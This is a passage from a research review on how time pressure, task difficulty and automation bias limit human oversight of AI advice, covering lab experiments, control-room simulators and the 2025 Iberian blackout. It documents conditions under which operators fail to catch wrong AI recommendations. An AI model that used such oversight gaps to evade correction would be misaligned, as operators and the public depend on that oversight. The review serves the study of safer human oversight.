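Advice raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points when participants saw the faces for 2 seconds and by 12.2 points when they saw them for 10. The difference is statistically significant but small (d = 0.24, about a quarter of a standard deviation). Participants also changed their answers more often at 2 seconds, in 17.7 per cent of trials against 14.8 per cent, which the paper's title calls increased reliance. Hua and colleagues point out another explanation, which is that people who saw the faces only briefly made more mistakes, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. The advice corrected, on balance, about 40 per cent of initial mistakes at 2 seconds and 38 per cent at 10, so participants were about equally willing to switch in both conditions.

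Participants could not tell good advice from bad. Whether they switched to the system's answer depended on how confident they were in their own. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched in 30 per cent of trials when the system was right and in 33 per cent when it was wrong. Among those who had been sure, the figure was 6.7 per cent in both cases.

The published counts from the face-matching experiment imply that participants caught only about a quarter of the system's errors and rejected about 17 per cent of its correct answers. The worked example assumed that reviewers would catch 60 per cent of errors and reject 1 per cent of correct answers. With the face-matching figures, review would do slightly worse than no review, even if operators always had enough time. Participants in the experiment also did worse than the system would have done alone, averaging 78.9 per cent after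 advice compared with its 92.3 per cent.

It remains unclear whether haste makes wrong advice harder to catch. The last column of the table suggests that it does, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29), and with only two errors per viewing time, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Hua and colleagues also ran an earlier version with an easier set of faces, which gave the same pattern of results without reaching significance. Because the experiment limited the time for viewing but not for answering, it resembles an upset in which the operator glimpsed the readings before the screen changed. Its results apply less to an operator who can go back to live instruments.

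### An aid that did not help

Airport screeners work under time pressure. In an experiment reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with a limit of either 5 or 10 seconds a bag. They uncovered each image piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it each participant searched. Each participant judged 240 images, half of them with an aid that framed the image in red for a threat or green for none. The aid was right 85 per cent of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed threat in every 60 images.

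Participants given 10 seconds per bag judged 90.4 per cent of bags correctly, and those given 5 seconds judged 83.7 per cent correctly. The aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3 to 86.3 per cent, and did so about equally under both time limits. Time pressure accounted for roughly 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy and the aid for 2 per cent.

Most of the extra errors under time pressure were missed threats. Some of these may have been timeouts, because the researchers counted a late answer as "no threat". One participant in the 5-second group never declared an empty bag safe in time and let the clock run out instead. If a system's owner sets a default response for timeouts, some operators might likewise start letting the time run out instead of answering.

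More than one in five of the aid's red frames were wrong. Participants found about 90 per cent of threats with or without the aid, but their accuracy on harmless bags fell from about 87 to 83 per cent when they used it, presumably because they believed some of the false alarms.

Rieger and colleagues attribute the result to the aid's quality, since people who are more accurate than an aid benefit from it only if they know when to ignore it. This explanation fits the 10-second group well but the 5-second group less well, because that group scored slightly below the 85 per cent it would have achieved by always copying the aid. In earlier experiments, Rice and colleagues found the opposite, that a highly reliable aid could offset the effects of time pressure. Rieger and colleagues note that those experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid.

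These results are compatible. An aid improves decisions most when it is more accurate than the person and the person has too little time to do well alone, as with faces seen for 2 seconds. The same conditions make the person a poor overseer, because someone who cannot judge the case unaided has little basis for overruling the aid. Task difficulty seems to have a similar effect to haste. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants classifying shapes sought help more often when the shapes were hard to tell apart, and the help influenced them more. Invalid cues then made them less efficient.

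Errors of omission are largely untested here, because the luggage aid missed only two threats per participant. The mouse records suggest how such errors could arise. With the aid, participants stopped searching harmless bags sooner and uncovered less of the image. This was usually sensible, because only about one green frame in 23 was wrong, but it could also lead participants to overlook a threat that the aid had missed.

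Time pressure also narrowed the area that people searched effectively. In the experiment, 70 per cent of the threats appeared in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 5 seconds found threats there 4.8 percentage points more often than elsewhere, while those with 10 seconds found them equally often everywhere. Falling back on experience works well for familiar faults but poorly for a kind of AI error the operator has not met, which is when oversight matters most.

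### Judging before or after seeing the advice

If advice anchors people, an obvious remedy is to have them commit to their own judgment first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this on mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half rated each case before seeing an assessment supposedly from an AI, and half rated it afterwards. The assessment was right for the first two cases and wrong for the third.

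On the third case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first gave the correct rating, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. The first group then saw the wrong answer too and could confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43.2 per cent, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2 per cent at the same step.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. On a 100-point scale of guilt, participants who judged before seeing the AI's advice rated innocent defendants at 18 and guilty ones at 80. Those who had already seen wrong advice rated them at 28 and 71, differences of about half a standard deviation. Once both groups had seen the AI's three wrong assessments, about 30 per cent of each group corrected all three.

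In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants agreed with the wrong advice, while 58 gave the correct rating and 67 chose "medium". Those 67 had noticed that something was wrong but hadn't worked out the right answer. In the review calculation, every caught error counted as solved, but this result suggests that an operator may well reject a recommendation and still not know what to do. However, the rating scale probably encouraged compromise, and a control room doesn't always offer a middle option.

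Judging first had better results in two other experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite. In Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial risk, people who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. In an experiment on food by Buçinca and colleagues, people who answered first coped better with wrong advice. So the effect of judging first on final decisions may depend on the task, or on how people enter their second answer.

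It may also depend on what people know when they make their first decision. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had participants approve or abort the landing of a Mars probe. Each participant decided once, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Before the first decision, some saw information on satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, while others saw only charts of the proposed trajectory.

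In the phase with 90 participants, where the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, this background information significantly reduced agreement with wrong advice. Even the best-informed participants accepted wrong advice about 40 per cent of the time, and the information increased their mental effort. The test conditions were also favourable, because the AI failed only in certain weather, so participants who could see the weather had a pattern to learn.

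Neither of these teams set a time limit, though judging before seeing the advice takes longer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) says that late advice slows people down but reduces overreliance. It reports an experiment that tested whether time pressure increases overreliance when advice comes first. In its pilot studies, many participants said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, so an average rate of agreement can describe almost no one's behavior.

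In the previous section's tank example, operators had 10 minutes and a median review time of 6, and about 15 per cent ran out of time. If forming their own view first added an assumed 2 minutes to the median, about 33 per cent would run out. Agudo and colleagues also recommend that a third party settle disagreements between person and AI, and that step alone could use up the remaining time.

Judging first has one advantage even when time is short. An operator who has already decided on an action can fall back on that decision when time runs out, instead of having only the AI's advice. This would reduce the harm from some timeouts, provided the operator's unaided judgment is good.

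### Tasks that keep changing

Kerstholt, at the Dutch research institute TNO, studied decisions about a system that deteriorates while people are deciding what to do. This is much closer to a process upset than judging faces, bags or court cases, which don't change in that time. No automation advised the participants. In Kerstholt (1992), *Decision making in a dynamic task environment*, students watched a graph of a simulated runner's fitness. Fitness began at 100, and the runner collapsed if it reached 0. When it declined, students could ask for information on the runner's temperature, heart rate or dehydration and then apply a treatment. Two in three declines were false alarms that reversed by themselves. The time pressure came from the speed of the decline, with no separate deadline.

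| Speed of decline (points per second) | Time from full fitness to collapse | Real declines handled correctly, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 seconds | 95% | 97% |
| 1 | 100 seconds | 88% | 87% |
| 2 | 50 seconds | 78% | 76% |

Each experiment had 20 participants, and each participant faced only four real declines at each speed, but the drop in performance was significant in both experiments.

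The students failed because they started too late. They waited for about the same fitness level before asking for information, however fast the runner was declining. A level of 55 leaves 110 seconds in a slow decline and less than 28 in a fast one. Slow thinking was not the problem, since in the first experiment they cut the time between receiving the decisive information and applying a treatment from 12.7 seconds to 7.8, and their dosing got no worse.

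In the second experiment every collapse cost them money, and they did start somewhat earlier when the decline was fast, but still not early enough. They lost an average of 1.18 guilders in the fast condition, where Kerstholt calculated that asking early and often would have cost about 0.17. (They saw no running total of their earnings, so they had little chance to learn this.)

An operator who waits for a familiar reading before investigating would make the same mistake in a fast upset. A display showing the time left until the Last Time To Decide might prevent this, though Kerstholt did not test one.

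Participants had reason to wait, since most of the runner's declines needed no treatment. In *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, Kerstholt (1994) therefore set the share of false alarms at 25, 50 or 75 per cent in an experiment with 30 students. As false alarms became more common, participants began their diagnosis later, took longer to process the information and performed worse. It made no difference whether the runner's spontaneous recovery came at a predictable level.

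This complicates the case for early-warning AI, which rests on giving operators more time. A more sensitive detector will usually raise more false alarms, and operators who learn to wait and see could lose some, possibly all, of the time gained by the earlier warning.

One advantage of a changing process is that people can act, watch the effect and correct themselves. To test this, Kerstholt and Pieters (1994), in *A comparison of decision making behaviour*, gave 36 students either the live graph or a version of the task with a single diagnosis and no graph. With plenty of time, the students with the graph achieved better outcomes, although they worked more slowly and combined the information less well. Under high time pressure, their outcomes were no better.

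The students' reasoning, however, improved under time pressure, as they worked faster and combined the information more accurately. Kerstholt and Pieters conclude that people put in more effort when the task demands it and become careless when they can correct mistakes later. Moderate time pressure may therefore help an operator concentrate, but it cannot restore the lost opportunity to try something and see whether it works.

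Real processes often restrict that opportunity further, because dead time and inertia delay the effects of an action. Kerstholt and Pieters cite experiments by Brehmer on firefighting and by Sterman on economic management, in which people did badly largely because they misread feedback, especially delayed feedback. They add that the simulations were also complicated, so participants may have failed partly because they did not understand the system. An AI that predicted the delayed effect of an action could help with either difficulty, but the operator would then have another prediction to check.

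### From participants to operators

Most of these experiments randomly assigned people to conditions or tested the same people under several conditions, so they can establish cause and effect. Shorter time limits made people less accurate, and wrong advice drew them away from correct answers. The experiments don't show how large these effects would be in a control room.

Training should reduce some of the effects of time pressure. Kerstholt (1994), in a further report on the runner task, found that high time pressure impaired the way people combined information only if they had received minimal training. Without instructions on how to approach the task, however, even well-trained participants did not adopt the best strategy. An owner might conclude that operators need explicit instructions on when to start investigating as well as practice in diagnosis. The experiment involved no AI advice,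 so it does not show whether training helps people to recognise wrong advice. The claim by Parasuraman and colleagues that expertise does not reduce automation bias is a reason for doubt.

Participants also had little to lose. *Stressed and rushed?*, an article by the researchers in the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, describes experiments with 42 people that used a mock job interview to induce stress. Stress had little or no effect on the quality of decisions unless it was combined with time pressure. If the same is true of operators, an experiment that only sets a time limit will underestimate the effect of a real emergency, which also causes fear. However, a mock interview is much less stressful than an overheating reactor.

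Agreement with automated advice can be much higher at work than in the laboratory. Officials in Catalonia's prisons disagree with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in only 3.2 per cent of cases, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only about 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not prove that officials trust the system blindly, because the 3.2 per cent covers all ratings and the 18 per cent covers only the high ones. Volunteers in the mock trials, by contrast, rejected most of the wrong advice, and Agudo and colleagues say that the discrepancy needs further research.

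The rarity of failures probably also matters. The imperfect aids in these experiments were wrong in 8 to 40 per cent of cases, and participants usually met their first error within minutes, whereas an operator may go months without seeing a serious one. People who know that an adviser often errs have good reason to stay alert, so the experiments could overstate how vigilant people would be in practice. However, operators know their plant and have independent instruments, advantages that participants in the face-matching experiments lacked.

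Experimenters cannot easily study aids as reliable as a good industrial system, because the errors are so rare. If an AI is wrong once in 100 recommendations, they would need about 5,000 recommendations to observe how people respond to 50 errors.

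## Simulator studies with control-room tasks

In a control-room simulator, participants use realistic screens, alarms and written procedures while a mathematical model simulates the plant or network. They have to find the problem among many readings, and their actions affect the conditions they face minutes later. Participants in the face-matching and luggage experiments, by contrast, judged one picture at a time. Some simulator studies use licensed crews. Researchers can give everyone the same fault and time the response, which would be unsafe in a working plant.

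A simulator study tests oversight only if the AI is sometimes wrong. When every recommendation is right, the participants who accept them fastest get the best results, so the study measures how useful the AI is as an assistant.

### A suggestion box in a chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. (The paper's group sizes, 23 without AI support and 25 with it, add up to 48.) Both groups could click on any alarm to open its procedure. The AI group also had a suggestion box that named the cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and gave a shortened version of the procedure. For some steps it added an exact controller setting. The AI changed nothing by itself, so a human was in the loop.

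Two models produced the advice. A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, identified the fault and chose the procedure. A neural network trained by trial and error in the simulation (deep reinforcement learning) calculated the setting. If the setting fell within the range that the probabilistic model allowed, the box showed it. Otherwise, the box showed only the range. This check takes none of the operator's time, but both models use the same process readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

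Each participant faced three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The pressure controller on the methanol tank fails and nitrogen stops flowing in, while a pump keeps drawing methanol out. The pressure falls, and air may enter the tank and form a flammable mixture. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The backup starts slowly, so the participant has to slow the pump to delay the fall in pressure.
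3. A temperature controller fails in the heat recovery section, and more alarms follow. Adjusting the cooling water does not solve the problem, and a supervisor advises that somebody has to fix it out in the plant. Until then, the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating.

Abbas and colleagues recorded the plant's condition and the participants' actions, eye-tracking data and pulse. They used questionnaires to measure workload and situation awareness (how well participants understood what the process was doing). They averaged each person's results over the three upsets and rescaled them from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows the direction of each difference but gives no times in seconds. It also includes no significance tests.

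| Measure | AI group compared with the group without AI |
|---|---|
| Recovery of the plant and severity of the consequences | Nearly the same |
| Time to first action, to last action and to recovery | Shorter |
| Match with the settings in the procedure manual | Closer |
| Number of alarms, and of process screens opened | Lower |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower in the results and discussion, higher in the abstract and conclusion |
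| Overall performance | Worse in the results, better in the discussion |

The AI group acted sooner, but the plant ended up in much the same condition. The contradiction about overall performance is hard to resolve because the researchers graded performance by recovery time, and the AI group recovered faster. The lower figure for situation awareness is more credible because it comes from the detailed results and fits the eye-tracking records, in which the AI group looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures.

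The suggestion box could warn participants before the alarm, so their shorter reaction times may partly reflect the earlier warning and do not prove that they decided faster. This advantage seems to have shrunk as alarms accumulated. Abbas and colleagues observe that participants with the AI then had difficulty recovering the plant and following the recommended settings precisely.

The paper reports no case in which the AI's advice was wrong. It treats the network's settings as optimal and counts any departure from them as the participant's error, so in this experiment checking the advice could only slow participants down. One participant who checked the advice against the written procedures recovered more slowly, with more alarms and worse consequences, than another who followed the advice and its settings, though a comparison of two people is weak evidence. Participants who trusted the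 AI more also reacted faster, which would have been a disadvantage if the advice had been wrong.

The participants were students without control-room expertise, and Abbas and colleagues want to repeat the work with real operators. Experienced operators might gain less from a box that names the fault, since they would recognise more faults themselves. They would also be better able to notice bad advice.

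The researchers also built a model that predicts when a participant is about to fail, using logs of the process, the alarms and the participants' use of the screens. It identified failures in the third upset with 95.8 per cent accuracy, often well in advance, but it still needs testing on new people. They suggest that the AI could offer to take over when the model predicts a failure, but act only after the operator confirms. The operator would then receive the request when, according to the model, they are no longer coping, which is when the timeout in the earlier calculation would be most likely.

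CODA, an air traffic control project, has also tried predicting a person's mental state to adapt the automation. It reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue from its early exercises with controllers. These gains are useful, but they may not make controllers better at catching errors.

The formaldehyde researchers have since focused on this kind of prediction. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked whether operators' behaviour can predict a correct response to an alarm. They compared four groups of 23 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, one of which had AI support. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) studied the bodily effects of decision support.

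### Faster decisions at a nuclear plant

When something abnormal happens at a nuclear plant, the crew first has to identify the right procedure. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested a system that helps with this choice. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and they had to pass a qualification test after training. According to Abbas and colleagues, the system cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent and raised decision accuracy by 18 per cent. Participants also reported less mental workload and preferred having the system.

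Cutting decision time by a quarter can substantially reduce timeouts when operators are working near a deadline. In the tank example, operators have 10 minutes to respond to an ordinary alarm and take a median of 4. On the assumed curve, cutting the median to 3 minutes would reduce timeouts from about 3 per cent to under 1 per cent.

That calculation then assumed that an operator who also had to check an AI's advice would need a median of 6 minutes. In the chemical and nuclear experiments, by contrast, people with advice were quicker than people without it. One plausible reason is that the AI finds the relevant procedure, which saves the operator time without any loss of care. Another is that people stop looking for alternatives once they have an answer. Both would shorten decision times, so researchers have to compare how people handle right and wrong advice to tell them apart. An overall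 fall in errors does not provide that comparison.

Automation can also help by reducing the work that follows the decision, which would leave operators more of the available time to think. Abbas and colleagues describe a nuclear system for the first stage of an emergency that cut the number of operator tasks by 95 per cent in scenario tests. It works from fixed rules, which somebody must revise as conditions change, and its developers acknowledge that its effectiveness needs rigorous verification.

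### Three seconds to recommend, and then a review

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant for power-grid operators. When the assistant predicts that a line will overload, it searches for ways to reroute the current by switching connections at substations, and produces a ranked list in less than three seconds. The operator can test each candidate in a simulation of the network before approving one.

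Fuxjäger and colleagues, from the Vienna company enliteAI, write that operators can therefore use the recommendations without losing valuable time. They say operators have several hours to put a remedy in place for foreseeable congestion, and a few minutes after an unexpected fluctuation or equipment failure. Three seconds is negligible in either case. However, they did not test operators or measure how long a review takes. If testing each candidate took a minute, an assumed figure, testing a list of five would take most or all of the time available in the urgent case. An operator in a hurry would probably look at only the top one or two.

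The remedy also affects how much time is left for review. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) point out that operators can switch connections quickly, whereas starting generation can take a few hours. An assistant that finds a switching solution therefore moves the Last Time To Decide closer to the overload and gives the operator longer to think.

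Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested the AI on a simulated network of 118 substations. The AI's survival rate was 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a system that could only change generator output, and it cut the cost of those changes by 60 per cent. They expect smaller savings in practice, partly because operators may avoid switching actions that bring little benefit.

They then tested what happens when the forecast behind a plan is wrong. The AI planned its switching for one pattern of wind generation, which the researchers then changed. In two versions, all wind generation rose or fell by 10 per cent. In the other two, it rose by 25 per cent in one half of the network and fell by 25 per cent in the other. More than three-quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made the overloads much worse, to an extent the researchers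 call potentially disastrous.

An operator would find such an error hard to catch because the recommendation is right for the expected weather, and a simulation using the same wind forecast will confirm it. To find the fault, the operator has to doubt the forecast and run the simulation again with different wind, which takes more time. Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest building this kind of analysis into the assistant. If the assistant displayed how each option performs under several forecasts, the operator would not have to think of the test, but the display would cover only the uncertainties that the designers had included.

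These results come from plans that used switching alone. When the forecast was correct, plans that combined switching with changes in generation left less than half a per cent of the original congestion, compared with about 5 per cent for switching alone. The researchers did not repeat the wind test with combined plans, so the test may overstate the errors of the complete system.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a replica of a grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers could time reviews properly. The room has 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. For an experiment on a machine-learning recommender, the researchers sought people with substantial expertise in contingency analysis, the study of whether a grid would survive the loss of a line or other element. Because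 of pandemic restrictions, participants worked alone instead of in a team. In a real control room, an operator may spend part of the available time consulting a colleague, who may also spot a mistake.

More evidence could come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity networks, railways and air traffic control that runs until March 2027. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* provides for two validation campaigns. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's progress report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with methods for assessing workload, trust and user experience, but contains no results from trials with operators. The project has also developed software that simulates cyberattacks and failures to test how robust the AI is. Researchers could use the same disturbances to test operators by letting the AI give bad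 advice and recording how long operators took to reject it.

So far, grid operators' main experience of such advice comes from less urgent work. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. It helps operators manage congestion a day ahead, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). That schedule leaves time for even a slow and careful review.

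### Examining AI air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have software that flags possible conflicts between aircraft, but they have to work out the solutions themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to measure how close AI is to doing this work. The team comes from the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. In the test, instructors watch the AI control simulated traffic alone and then grade it as they would a trainee. Despite the paper's title, nobody supervises or corrects the AI during the test.

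The researchers adapted NATS's five-month basic course, which follows requirements set by the aviation regulator. Each AI agent could practise on about 30 exercises and then took three new half-hour ones. An agent called Hawk followed rules that the developers had derived from expert interviews, while Falcon used numerical optimisation to search for efficient routes. To pass, an agent needed a satisfactory grade in all four competencies.

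| Satisfactory grade in: | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents kept aircraft at least the required 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. They failed on safety because the course also requires controllers to give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed, whatever the weather or the pilots' response times. The assessor found that Hawk had not ensured this in six cases and had given one unsafe instruction.

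An alarm that sounded only when aircraft came too close would have missed all these faults. The instructors found them by studying how the agents worked. However, they had no traffic to control and could write their reports afterwards, so the test does not show whether a working controller would have recognised an unsafe instruction in time to cancel it.

Human judges also differ. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by AI. Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, and the instructors were as consistent in grading AI as in grading trainees. But the average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the performances identically. A controller reviewing an AI's instructions might well accept something a colleague would reject.

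The course's definition of safety could help with time pressure. If every instruction keeps the aircraft safely apart until someone intervenes, a controller who finishes a review late loses only some efficiency. Reactor operators have no equivalent safeguard when the temperature is already rising out of control.

A test of oversight would give controllers the AI's proposals and ask them to decide. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of research on automation that explains itself, found that participants responded to proposals in six of its studies (35 per cent). In one, they acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected solutions to conflicts. In others, they assigned unmanned vehicles to tasks, and some had to check the automation's plans against set criteria. Those criteria make checking more orderly than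 it is during an upset, when the operator first has to work out what to check.

### Taking over from automation

An operator on the loop has to notice that the AI has gone wrong and then control a process that the AI has been running. The out-of-the-loop problem makes both harder. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the classic account of this problem, with power grids as one of its opening examples. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the cases it cannot handle. Marot and colleagues summarise the consequence as a warning that operators need more skill and a lighter workload than before, because the cases left to them are the newest and most difficult.

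Routine work also gives operators practice. As automation takes over more of it, they work through fewer problems themselves. They also go longer between interventions when the automation becomes more reliable. Improving an AI may therefore leave operators less able to take over from it.

Marot and colleagues at the French grid company RTE apply this argument to AI advice. Operators today know their part of the grid in depth, and learning a different one can take months. Persuasive recommendations could lead them to rely on the AI and gradually lose that knowledge, with "potentially catastrophic consequences" when the AI fails. The researchers want operators to keep solving problems by hand and training regularly, and the AI to build operators' skills as well as save time.

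Marot and colleagues also explain why experience helps only partly. New operators have to reason slowly through unfamiliar situations, so they may not decide in time, and their narrow focus can make them miss new information. Experts recognise most situations at once and decide quickly, but they can be overconfident and overlook an unusual detail. An expert is therefore more likely to finish a review before the deadline, but may do so by relying on a pattern that does not quite apply. The argument draws on general psychology, and Marot and colleagues did not test it on operators.

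Operators can lose their understanding of the process within one session, as the lower situation awareness in the formaldehyde experiment suggests. The group with lower awareness opened fewer process screens, so its members would have had less information to work from if the advice had suddenly stopped. Operators' skills fade over months or years, too slowly to measure in an experiment lasting an afternoon.

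Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) assesses semi-automatic train operation, using a simulation in which people played several roles at once. The traffic controllers' workload rose, while people in monitoring roles, according to the report, may have too little to do and lose their skills. The automation was conventional, but AI could redistribute work in the same way. An owner who measures only the driver's workload would miss the extra load on the controller, who may have the least time to review anything.

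*Shadow operator* (2023), a paper on training for plants that separate air into its component gases, reports how long operators took to take over from an automatic controller. Two novice operators watched the controller change the plant's output, for instance from 18,000 to 19,000 cubic metres an hour. The researchers had programmed it to make wrong decisions at certain moments, and the operators had to take control quickly when it did. Each operator did three such tasks, and the shortest delay between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds.

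Part of that delay came from the process itself. A wrong decision took a while to affect the readings, so the operators had nothing to notice at first. Any operator on the loop faces this dead time and inertia, and thinking faster does not remove it. An operator who must approve each action in advance can catch the error before it enters the process, provided there is time to request approval.

A takeover time of 114 seconds would use up about a fifth of the 10 minutes available for the tank, and the operator would still have to repair the damage. The final collapse in the Spanish blackout took 22 seconds. The experiment had only two participants, both novices who had been told to intervene, so its takeover times cannot be generalized. Someone who had seen the controller work correctly for a year might take much longer, and an experienced operator who knew the plant well might take less.

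The operator who had trained with the automatic controller took over sooner than the one who had not. The slower operator then faced a plant in worse condition and scored lower. In an accelerating process, delay shortens the time left and makes the remaining task harder. The paper attributes the result to the training method, but with only one operator in each condition, the difference could also be due to individual ability.

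Licensed nuclear crews would be a better guide to professional performance. The American time criteria, which Lee and colleagues trace to simulator measurements, allow the most time for the rarest events, 26 minutes when the response requires one manipulation. An AI failure that crews have never seen would presumably take at least as long to handle, since crews have procedures and training for the accidents the criteria cover.

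Operators can take over with less delay if they know in advance that a takeover is coming. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for a grid assistant that raises an alarm early when it has little confidence in its own actions, so that the operator can rebuild their understanding of the situation before having to act. This could work for a congested network that the AI detects as unfamiliar. The controller in the air separation experiment gave no such warning, and neither would a grid assistant that had high confidence in a plan made for the wrong wind conditions.

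## Accident investigations: what operators could and could not stop

The accidents in this section bear on AI oversight only by analogy, because AI did not cause any of them and none of the operators was reviewing advice from an AI. They are worth studying because, unlike the students in the simulators, these operators ran real plants, where wrong decisions and unnecessary shutdowns both cost money. Operators had about a minute to act in the 2025 blackout of Spain and Portugal. In a North American blackout, a refinery explosion in Wales and an oil spill in Michigan, they had hours and still did not take the action that would have worked.

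### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a network. Equipment tolerates only a limited range of voltages, and protective devices disconnect a generator or transformer when the voltage goes too high. On Europe's 400-kilovolt lines, the harmonised range is 380 to 420 kilovolts.

Grid companies control voltage mainly with reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Active power is the part that lights lamps and turns motors. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power while a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

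A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power. It is either on or off, so it lowers the voltage by a fixed step (static control). A generator with suitable controls can adjust its absorption continuously as the voltage moves (dynamic control). According to the power engineer Bialek (2026), only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic control in Spain at the time, few of them in the south. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less, which pushed the voltage up.

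Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of ENTSO-E's final report, describes two oscillations that disturbed the grid in the half hour before the collapse. In an oscillation, power surges back and forth along the lines between regions, and if the surges grow, they can split the network. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's expert panel traced it to the electronic converters of generators in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, involved much of the continent.

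Operators in Spain and France followed a joint protocol. They reduced exports, reconnected lines inside Spain and switched the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed flow. Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs Spain's high-voltage grid, says this switch has been highly effective over the years. With these measures, operators had just controlled two hazards by hand.

The same measures also raised the voltage, because they left some lines carrying less power. The operators had also disconnected shunt reactors to bring the voltage back up when it dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, with the oscillations over and the voltage below 420 kilovolts, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E.

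| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and small wind and solar units by another 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts start to disconnect across several provinces |
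| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of the continent |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

The trade publication Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours.

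Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the Granada trip, and another 19 seconds before the Badajoz trip. ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the remaining shunt reactors by hand in that time. The shortest nuclear time criterion described earlier allows five minutes for diagnosis alone.

Even those 57 seconds are more than an alarm could have given operators. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. An alarm at the top of the permitted range would have sounded 5 kilovolts before generators could start to disconnect, or at the same moment, leaving operators almost no time to respond unless the voltage rose very slowly. An alarm at 420 kilovolts would have left a margin of 15 or 20 kilovolts. The panel recommended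 that Spain keep strictly to the 420-kilovolt limit.

Voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value, or 440 kilovolts, for only 16 seconds, according to part of the final report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026). Europe's scheme for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so this overvoltage did not qualify, even though it blacked out two countries. The scheme grades incidents afterwards, but an operator's alarm with the same 30-second delay would not have sounded.

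### What automatic equipment would have changed

The panel recommended that grid companies control shunt reactors automatically. Red Eléctrica replies that reactors are static devices, unsuited to replacing the dynamic control that was missing. The company denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

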